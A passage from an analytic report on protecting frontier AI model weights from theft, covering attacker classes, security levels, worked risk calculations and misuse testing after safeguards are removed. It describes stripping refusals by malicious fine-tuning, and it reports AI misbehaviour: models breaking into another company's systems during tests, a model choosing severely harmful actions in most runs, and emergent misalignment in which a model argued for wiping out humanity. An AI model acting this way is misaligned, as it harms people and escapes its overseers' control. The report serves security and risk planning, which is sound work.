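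The security level recommended in the row on automated research, SL4, doesn't quite match the attackers. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, which SL4 isn't designed to stop. Anthropic writes that the requirement should follow the strongest plausible attacker. A planner who applies that rule would mark such a model as exposed to OC5 attackers even after its developer had reached SL4.

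These are also recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. For models that can automate research, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to reach SL4.

The policy has no row for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that offensive cyber ability isn't one of its four threat categories, although the commentator considers it the biggest driver of change in the report. The planner with the flaw-finding model therefore has to add the row. It should include crime syndicates, because break-ins pay and skilled hackers are scarce, and state services, because the model would let them do more of what they already do well. It should also include small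 groups if the model can carry out an attack with little human help.

### Rival developers under a common safety regime

Anthropic makes one exception to defending against the strongest attacker. Developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. The reasoning seems to be that theft is most dangerous when the thief is less careful with the model than its developer was. If a rival had to use the same safeguards and secure its copy equally well, a theft would still be a crime and a commercial loss, but it would add little to the chance of a catastrophe.

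A planner should record such a rival as "exposed, but under the regime", because the rival could still take the weights and the exception would lapse if it left the regime or the regime stopped working. The exception also wouldn't cover a foreign intelligence service that helps the rival, unless that service's government had accepted the same rules.

Partial membership may save less money than it appears to, because the strongest attacker outside the regime determines the required level of security. If five states could mount OC4 operations and four of them joined, the developer would still need SL4 against the fifth. No regime of this kind seems to exist yet, so the clause doesn't take anyone off the list.

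### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 drew on security reviews of the two companies. Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

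Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because reviewers without that access may miss controls and rate a company too low, or miss weaknesses and rate it too high.

The objection makes little difference to the verdict on states because Anthropic had conceded that point in August. In its risk report, it put two kinds of attacker out of scope for its current protections: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). Anthropic added that no leading developer can stop such attackers and, as Faisal reports, that it is investing heavily in becoming able to. For OpenAI, the evidence consists of the disputed reviews, Rosen's judgement and the remark about leading developers by Anthropic, a competitor.

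The disagreement over the rating matters most for crime syndicates, because RAND's scale gives no assurance against them below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies "at or below" that level, but the summary above the article puts them "below" it. Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop attackers such as cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Without published test results, an outside reviewer should probably mark crime syndicates as "uncertain" for both companies, and state services as "exposed".

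EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies and not to particular models. A company may guard some models better than others. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections, which include controls against weight theft, and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less extensive ASL-2 protections. A planner should therefore make a separate exposure table for each model, or at least for each level of protection.

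The February report also limits which misusers it considers. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considered individuals or small groups with limited resources, and for new ones it considered moderately resourced actors such as teams with expert support. A leading state's weapons programme fits neither description. A reviewer needs to check both this limit and the August exclusions, which concern who steals a model, because one attacker may steal a model that another later uses to do harm. These limits don't establish whether the company's risk ratings allow for the attackers it leaves out.

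Mehta reports that Rosen has also called for the US government to share classified threat assessments with AI companies. These assessments would be particularly useful for judging motive.

### Evidence that can change a verdict

A developer can change an entry to "not exposed" by producing evidence about that attacker. The most direct evidence is a trial attack by outsiders with similar resources, which for a crime syndicate means about ten professionals working for several months. A failed two-week attempt by three consultants is only weak evidence that the syndicate would fail too, although a successful one would show that the weights are exposed.

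Even in a well-matched test, a single failed attempt is weak evidence of security, because attackers with a 50 per cent chance of success would still fail half the time. To rule out a success rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need to see 59 independent attempts fail in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At RAND's upper budget of $1 million for an OC3 operation, those attempts would cost up to $59 million. The same evidence about OC4 attackers would cost up to $590 million.

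A developer has to combine tests with evidence that whole routes to the weights are closed, which audits can supply. An auditor checks whether each defence exists, works and covers every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud partners. This can reveal gaps that no tester tried, though testers may find routes that weren't on the auditor's list. For OC5 attackers, whose methods may be years ahead of public knowledge, neither tests nor audits are likely to be enough without help from a government.

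Outsiders also need some way to check the evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on weight security but redacts its caveats on six of them, and readers can't tell which six. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge how far to trust any single control. An independent reviewer with access to the full report could make that judgment.

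Anthropic requires such a review only when a report covers models past its threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that the public couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August report. The policy also requires reviewers to have expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks, although Anthropic may divide the work among specialists. Anthropic's roughly annual outside compliance check covers procedure, not results, so passing it wouldn't demonstrate security against any attacker.

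The evidence has to cover the model's whole life, starting with the first usable weights saved during training. Controls can lapse without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on its outside contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. These filters don't protect weights, but a lapse in weight security could stay hidden in the same way. A reviewer should therefore ask for continuous records as well as the latest inspection result.

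### Why later hardening comes too late

Better security doesn't recover a copy that an attacker has already stolen. Suppose a state service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights in their first year, and the developer then improves its security enough to cut the chance to 5 per cent a year. By the end of the second year, the probability that the service has the weights is 1 − (0.5 × 0.95), or 52.5 per cent. The improvement was worthwhile, because without it the probability would have been 75 per cent, but a reviewer who looked only at the second year's security would greatly underestimate the probability, at 5 per cent.

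The verdict therefore applies to a set of weights, not to a company. A model trained after the developer improves its security starts as not exposed, provided that the new security is in place from the beginning. The older model stays "exposed" until it is no longer worth worrying about, for example because anyone can download something equally dangerous. If the developer trains the old weights further to make a new version, the two versions need separate verdicts.

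Exposure can also get worse without another break-in. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. US authorities don't consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Still, someone who stole an encrypted file of weights without the key might be able to open it one day. A developer should record such a theft and consider whether the encryption will hold for as long as the model is dangerous.

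### Attackers who gain skill from AI

RAND described its classes in 2024 by people, time and money, and AI is changing how much an attacker can do with them. In 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against more than 30 organisations, with AI agents carrying out up to 90 per cent of the attack on their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says officials suspect that hackers with ties to China used Artex, an AI hacking tool that can automate attacks and target several organisations, in the recent break-ins at US agencies.

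The planner should therefore classify attackers by what they can do now, not by how many people they employ. A capable individual with good AI agents might belong in OC3, even though RAND describes that class as having ten professionals. AI also lets a group make more attempts on the same budget, so it is more likely to succeed at least once even if its skills don't improve.

Logs of failed attacks have also become harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A developer that notices a very skilful attempt therefore can't assume a state was responsible, and may not know which entry in the table to revise.

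Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair their own flaws, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicts that defences will improve more slowly than model capabilities. The planner should therefore date each verdict and review it whenever a model that is much better at hacking becomes available. That includes the developer's own model, since an attacker who stole it could use it to help steal the next one.

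### Copies that spread from the first thief

A crime syndicate that can't steal weights from the developer may still be able to get them from someone who did. An intelligence service would usually prefer to keep a stolen model to itself, because its advantage shrinks as others get the model. But it might share the model with allies or contractors, and the service or any of them could lose it. Even an agency as capable as the NSA has lost control of hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Within a month, the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to spread around the world.

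Insiders and criminals have more reason to sell. An employee who took the weights would probably lack the chips to make much use of them, and a syndicate might both use the weights and sell copies. For each "exposed" or "uncertain" entry, the planner should therefore ask who could get a copy from that attacker and how soon. If criminals get the model only after freely available ones have caught up, the leak adds little danger. There seems to be no good evidence on how often stolen weights would spread, so any figure is a guess.

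### The example in numbers

Suppose the yearly chance that the flaw-finding model is stolen from its developer is 1 per cent for small groups, 10 per cent for crime syndicates and 50 per cent for state services. These numbers are invented, and each applies to the class as a whole. Under presumed exposure, the verdicts in the model's exposure table replace these probabilities with 0, 0 and 1.

The table compares these values with two other calculations. One covers thefts over three years, assuming that the chance stays the same each year and that the years are independent. The other covers a single year and adds a 5 per cent chance that a copy reaches everyone through a state service. That 5 per cent is the service's 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that it then loses control of the copy.

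| Attacker | Chance of theft in one year | Chance over three years | Chance in one year, with spread from a state | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0 |
| Crime syndicates | 10% | 27% | 14.5% | 0 |
| State services | 50% | 88% | 50% | 1 |

The rule doubles the one-year figure for state services, but its estimate is close to their three-year figure. It is most misleading for crime syndicates. The rule counts them as 0 because they would probably fail in any given year, yet they have more than a one-in-four chance of getting the weights within three years. Even their one-year chance of 10 per cent is twice the 5 per cent cut-off from the earlier calculation, so a precaution with that cut-off would be worth taking against them.

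Most of the risk that small groups will get the weights comes from thefts by others. Their chance of getting the weights in a year rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent when the estimate includes the possibility that a state steals the weights and then loses control of its copy. Better defences against amateurs would not reduce this added risk, so the developer would have to stop the state from stealing the weights.

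## Re-estimating misuse with the developer's safeguards removed

To judge the danger posed by a 50 per cent chance that a state steals a model, the planner also needs to know how much harm the state could do with the weights. The developer's usual misuse estimate doesn't measure this, because it is based on people who use the model through a service with safeguards.

### Striking out the server-side safeguards

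Re-estimating misuse starts with a list of the safeguards that the existing estimate is based on. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) provides one for Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models called classifiers check questions and answers in real time and block those that could help with biological weapons. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and has firms search forums and black markets for more. It aims to fix jailbreaks within days or weeks, and it vets customers who need an exemption from the classifiers.

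The planner strikes out every item for an attacker who holds the weights, because someone with no filter to get around doesn't need a jailbreak. Some of this work would still continue after a theft, and the forum searches might even pick up talk of a stolen copy.

Removing the developer's safeguards can take away most of the basis for a risk rating. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed for its more capable models were filters, searches for jailbreaks, customer vetting and controls against weight theft. If someone has stolen the weights, the theft controls have failed and the others don't apply. The rating may still be right for the amateurs it concerns, who are unlikely to get a copy of the weights, but a planner can't reuse it for an attacker who has one.

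The planner shouldn't count on the refusals trained into the copied weights either, unless there is good evidence that they would survive further training. The model therefore also needs testing with its refusals removed, and again after malicious fine-tuning.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much removing safeguards can change an estimate of misuse. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly nothing without reducing its general ability. With further training in biology, the model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20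 per cent. The original zero reflected the model's refusals, so it was useless as an estimate of what someone with the weights could do.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score on a misuse test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on long virology tasks for its 2025 system card (the report that accompanies a new model), the finished model did better than versions without safety training. Testers should therefore test both kinds of model and keep the higher score. Even the higher score may be too low. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

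### A trial with people

A model that answers hard questions may still be of little use to someone planning an attack, so Anthropic ran a controlled trial for the Claude Opus 4 system card. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps required.

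The control group scored 25 per cent on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much before rounding. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, 1.70 times as much as the controls. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable if the ratio was no higher than 2.8, and had concluded that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections.

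It released the model with new filters and better security against non-state thieves. But a state that stole the weights would have something much closer to the version in the trial.

The 2.53 is imprecise because Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each of the two scores. At the extremes, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12), so a group this small can't reliably show which side of 2.8 a model is on. The trial also couldn't have shown a fivefold increase, because the controls scored 25 per cent and a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much.

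A score 2.53 times as high also would not mean 2.53 times as many successful attacks. Every participant made at least one critical error, so perhaps none of the plans would have worked. Anthropic calls written trials of this kind much weaker stand-ins for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. On the other hand, a thief would have longer than the trial's two days and could train the model further.

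*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports similar scores from a later virology trial of the company's Mythos Preview. The controls averaged 0.27, and people using the model as an agent averaged 0.68, again a ratio of about 2.5, although the two trials may not be comparable. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Plans with four critical errors would probably still fail, but a planner should watch the error count more closely than the ratio, because the ratio can't rise much further once the scores are high.

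Such trials were rare when Anthropic ran its first ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily run the missing trials on closed models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained in 2026 that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and don't have to publish the results.

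### The worst case after malicious fine-tuning

The model in Anthropic's trial had no safeguards, but nobody had trained it to be more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues added that training. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They had open release in mind, but this description also fits a thief. The minimum budget is at the upper limit of RAND's OC3 class, so some criminal groups might manage a cheaper version, and a state service could afford all of it.

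For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, some of which they wrote for the purpose. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The fine-tuned model still couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

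Malicious fine-tuning improved hacking much less. After the researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither this model nor o3 completed any attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in that kind of work.

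Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that about 367 attempts per puzzle would raise the success rate on professional puzzles to 75 per cent. They thought that so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible for one searching published code for flaws. A thief is well placed to search code this way, because no developer is counting the requests.

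OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). METR (2025) reviewed the method externally but didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

That verdict applies to a model from August 2025, and far more capable ones exist now. The procedure is still useful, but planners should allow for what it leaves out. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A thief who keeps the weights can also try methods invented after the test, so planners should repeat it on old weights when better methods appear.

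### Hacking tests from 2026

The main public tests of 2026 cover stronger models but do less to bring out their worst behaviour. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. They made no special effort to improve the models' performance and thought they had probably underestimated it slightly.

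AISI's results also indicate how cheap unsupervised use can be. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, and one by DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At these prices, money would hardly limit the total number of attempts a thief could make, though computing power would limit how many could run at once.

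In the same month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, ran the network test on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release within days. They tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) roughly compares the capabilities a thief could steal with those anyone could soon download.

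The leading US models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. The best two finished the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it once. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, the leading models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The test network had no defenders, so the results don't show how these models would do against a well-guarded bank. No one had fine-tuned the closed models for attack, so a determined thief might do better.

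### The risk formula

Suppose the planner now has test results for the flaw-finding model in the running example. They feed into two estimates for each attacker. *H* is the harm the attacker would do with the unprotected weights, and *S* is the harm it could do through the guarded service. If *e* is the chance that the attacker holds the weights, then:

risk = *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *S*

The test used to estimate *H* should match what the attacker could do to the model. A small group could probably do no more than remove the refusals, so testing the model without refusals may be enough. For a state, the planner needs the result after malicious fine-tuning. *S* comes from a different test, in which people attack the guarded service and the tester records what they can still get out of it.

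The values of *H* and *S* in the table are invented, on a scale where 100 is the harm that all small groups together would do in a year with the unprotected model. Small groups have the highest *H* because there are many of them and they have the most to gain from a model that supplies skill. States have the lowest *H* because they already employ good hackers, but the highest *S* because they are better at getting around filters and bans. The chances of theft are the one-year figures from the earlier example.

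| Attacker | *e* | *H* | *S* | Risk if theft is ignored | Risk with estimated *e* | Risk under presumed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 1% | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Crime syndicates | 10% | 60 | 3 | 3 | 8.7 | 3 |
| State services | 50% | 40 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 33.7 | 45 |

A developer who ignores theft gets a total of 9, and one who includes it gets 33.7. Including theft also lowers the estimated benefit of better filters. If they halved every *S*, the first developer's total would fall by half, to 4.5. The second's would fall by only a tenth, to 30.3, because most of the remaining harm comes from people the filters don't affect.

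Presumed exposure gives a more cautious total, 45, but it is more cautious only about states. For crime syndicates it gives 3, about a third of the 8.7 that comes from using the estimated chance of theft.

None of these totals allows for copies that spread. If the state's copy has a 5 per cent chance of reaching each of the other two classes, the total under the rule rises by about 8, to 53. The total from the estimated chances rises by about 7, to 41, and about two-thirds of that increase comes from small groups.

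The 5 per cent already allows for the possibility that the state never gets the weights. A planner who presumes that the state has them should use the full 10 per cent chance of a leak. The leak then adds 15.5, which brings the total under the rule to 60.5.

The formula also treats *e* and *H* as unrelated. If the syndicates most likely to steal a model would also do the most damage with it, the formula underestimates the risk.

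### What a stolen model adds to a downloadable one

The example has so far assumed that an attacker without this model has nothing comparable, but anyone can download a fairly good open-weight model, and it may refuse very little. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a thief could get much the same help from a free model, stealing this one adds little to what they can do, so the theft's marginal risk is low.

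The test results also depend on what Claude is compared with. Anthropic says its trials compared Claude with the internet because that was the most easily accessible alternative. Easily accessible alternatives now include open-weight models. A control group using one of those would probably score higher, so the measured benefit from the same Claude model would be smaller.

How long a stolen model keeps its advantage depends on how far behind open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag from the time open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores. By that measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and put the average lag between January and May at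 four months.

The lag is longer for hacking, the skill that matters more for the flaw-finding model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Judging by these figures, a thief's lead is often brief. Suppose a theft is equally likely at any time in the first year after a model's release, and open-weight models match it after 6.5 months. A thief who steals the model on the first day has a lead of 6.5 months, and one who steals it in the eighth month has none. The average lead is 6.5² / 24, or about 1.8 months. If open-weight models catch up in three months, the average falls to about 11 days.

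But these averages may understate what the thief gains. Developers use their strongest models internally before release, so someone who stole one then would have a longer lead. An overall lag can also hide a large gap in the ability that matters most. In the July test, Kimi K3 completed about half of the network attack but never took full control of a target in the set of real flaws, which is the ability that would matter to a bank robber.

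The timing of the lead matters too. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A thief gets the model during that time, and could do more damage in two months of searching for flaws in bank software before the banks have fixed them than in a year of searching afterwards.

### Why absolute risk still matters

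When governments were debating who should have access to Mythos, Uren (2026) took the argument from marginal risk much further, writing in a Lawfare newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate moot. On this view, restricting one model achieves little if attackers will soon have the ability anyway. The Kimi K3 results a month later suggest that this conclusion was premature for the hardest kinds of hacking, though open-weight models have improved since.

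If Uren is right, and a downloadable model lets each attacker in the running example do half of *H*, the attackers can do 50, 30 and 20 units of harm without stealing anything. The guarded service then adds no further harm, because anyone it turns away can use the downloadable model. Theft adds only the other half of *H*, multiplied by each attacker's chance of theft, which comes to 0.5 + 3 + 10, or 13.5 units.

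| Best downloadable model | Harm possible without the developer's model | Harm the developer's model adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Half as harmful | 100 | 13.5 | 113.5 |
| Equally harmful | 200 | 0 | 200 |

As the downloadable model improves, the harm added by the theft of the developer's model falls from 34 to zero, while total harm rises from 34 to 200. The developer could then correctly report that the theft added nothing, even though total harm would be nearly six times as high as before.

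Downloadable models can already do some of this harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to the same state. The chance that the state gets at least one model is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. But each developer's loss makes a difference only if the other four keep their weights, and the chance that it loses its weights while the others keep theirs is 0.2 × 0.8^4, or 8 per cent. All five could therefore call their own contribution small even though the state would probably get a model.

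Anthropic tries to deal with this in its February risk report by assessing both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. For absolute risk, it asks how much danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example with five developers, the absolute risk is the 67 per cent figure.

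OpenAI's researchers based their case for gpt-oss partly on marginal risk. In the conference version of their study, Wallace et al. (2026) conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing the model is limited. They compared it with open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned, so they may have overstated what it added. But Wallace and colleagues also warned in 2025 that a series of releases, each adding a little, could together bring open-weight models to a high or critical level of danger.

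The case for looking at absolute risk is probably strongest in biology. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years at best. A few months' lag in open-weight models wouldn't give defenders enough time. He opposed banning open-weight models as a category and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

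Marginal risk is the better guide for a developer deciding how much to spend on guarding one set of weights, since there is little point in paying for SL4 to protect something anyone can download. Absolute risk is the better guide for a government that wants to know whether hospitals and banks are ready, and for developers deciding together what none of them should build or release.

### The open-weight exemption

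The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a version of the marginal argument. The final version came out in July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Under the Code, a developer's security commitment doesn't cover a model if anyone can download a more capable one.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code, has a similar exemption. Its security measures apply only to models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight ...". Read literally, that could include any model that is as good as even one weak open-weight model, which is nearly all of them. The sensible reading is the one in the Code, where a model is exempt once some open-weight model is better.

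A model that only equals a downloadable one is therefore not exempt. The meaning of "inferior" is less clear for a model that is worse at most things and better at one. The flaw-finding model might be poor at chemistry and translation but still be the best available tool for breaking into banks. A careful reviewer would grant the exemption only if a single open-weight model was better at every dangerous ability under consideration, and would test both models after malicious fine-tuning. The exemption should also end if the developer trains the old weights into a stronger model.

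Within those limits, the exemption fits presumed exposure quite well. The planner still counts poorly guarded weights as stolen, but the theft adds almost nothing to the harm attackers could already do.

The exemption is a problem because it depends on what is available, not on whether it is safe. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Every developer with a slightly weaker model could then drop its security measures under the Code, however dangerous its own model was. METR's template would bar its hypothetical developer from openly releasing a model that gives non-experts expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. But a single company without such a rule could still trigger the exemption for all the others.

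## Judging loss of control when a thief runs the model

The misuse estimates cover intended harm, but a stolen model could also do serious harm that nobody, including the thief, intended. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can't reliably stop or correct it. The danger depends partly on the model's alignment (how closely its behavior matches what its developers want) and partly on the people and systems around it, which a thief doesn't get by copying the weights.

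In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic warned that stolen models might be "deliberately misused, given malign goals, or handled in ways that undermine other safety measures". Leaving misuse aside, a theft could lead to loss of control by four routes:

- The thief retrains the model and damages its alignment by accident.
- The thief gives the model harmful goals on purpose.
- The thief lets the model act widely on its own, with nobody monitoring it.
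- The theft narrows the developer's lead, and both sides cut safety work to move faster.

### Premises that hold only at the developer

A developer's argument that a model will stay under control combines evidence about the model with evidence about how the developer runs it. A theft would undermine several of the claims behind Anthropic's argument at once. Anthropic lists those claims in the February report and gives examples of events that would undermine each one.

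Monitoring is the most obvious safeguard lost when a thief runs the model. Anthropic would doubt its conclusions if a model worked in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what it did, and none of its staff could see what a stolen copy did. For some kinds of sabotage, Anthropic argues that catching a small share of attempts is probably enough, because one catch would prompt a search for the others. If monitors catch 5 per cent of attempts and a model makes 50, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one, but with no monitors the chance is zero.

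A developer also loses its ability to respond to incidents when a thief runs the model. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests in July 2026, OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It couldn't have done either to a copy on someone else's machines. Governments would have the same difficulty. Wasil, Smith and colleagues warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond to an emergency.

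The developer also restricts the model's permissions, meaning the systems it can reach and the actions it can take there. A thief decides what limits, if any, apply to the stolen copy. Anthropic assumes in its argument, for example, that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. A state that stole Claude could start relying on it that heavily without Anthropic finding out.

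A stolen model also stops receiving updates, so a thief who took Claude Mythos 5 would still have that version after Anthropic released models that did better in testing. Anthropic later rebuilt a hacking exercise that had gone wrong and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

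The last premise is that whoever runs the model knows its flaws. A developer has training records, test results and logs of past use, and even these may not be enough. Anthropic identified one incident from January 2026 only in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A thief who took only the weights would have none of those records and would have to discover the model's flaws by running it.

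The table uses invented figures to show the effect of removing the five protections one at a time. It assumes that the developer's usual workload would lead to 400 serious unwanted actions a year without protections. Monitoring and restricted permissions each stop four out of five of these actions, while incident response, updates and knowledge of flaws each halve the number.

| Protections | Serious unwanted actions a year |
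|---|---|
| All five in place | 2 |
| Without monitoring | 10 |
| Also without incident response | 20 |
| Also without restricted permissions | 100 |
| Also without updates | 200 |
| Also without knowledge of the model's flaws | 400 |

The model is equally well aligned in every row, yet the number of unwanted actions rises 200-fold. Real protections overlap more than those in this table. Incident response, for instance, does little once nobody is monitoring. But large increases are still plausible. After its incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A thief could write cautious instructions too, but would do so only if they wanted a cautious model.

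### Retraining that damages alignment by accident

A thief has several reasons to retrain a model, such as removing its refusals or making it better at a particular job. By Anthropic's own standard, the developer's safety evidence may not cover the retrained model. The February report says that small amounts of further training can significantly change alignment, so nearly every newly trained version needs at least a partial new audit. Anthropic exempts only adjustments that use less than 5 per cent of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and that it has good reason to think harmless.

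*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence, a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Betley's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad advice in many fields and with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks.

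Domingues and colleagues tested how far the effect varies. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and compared the results with the original models on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in misbehavior after training divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved in 10 per cent of its answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards would score 0.45/0.9, or 0.5.

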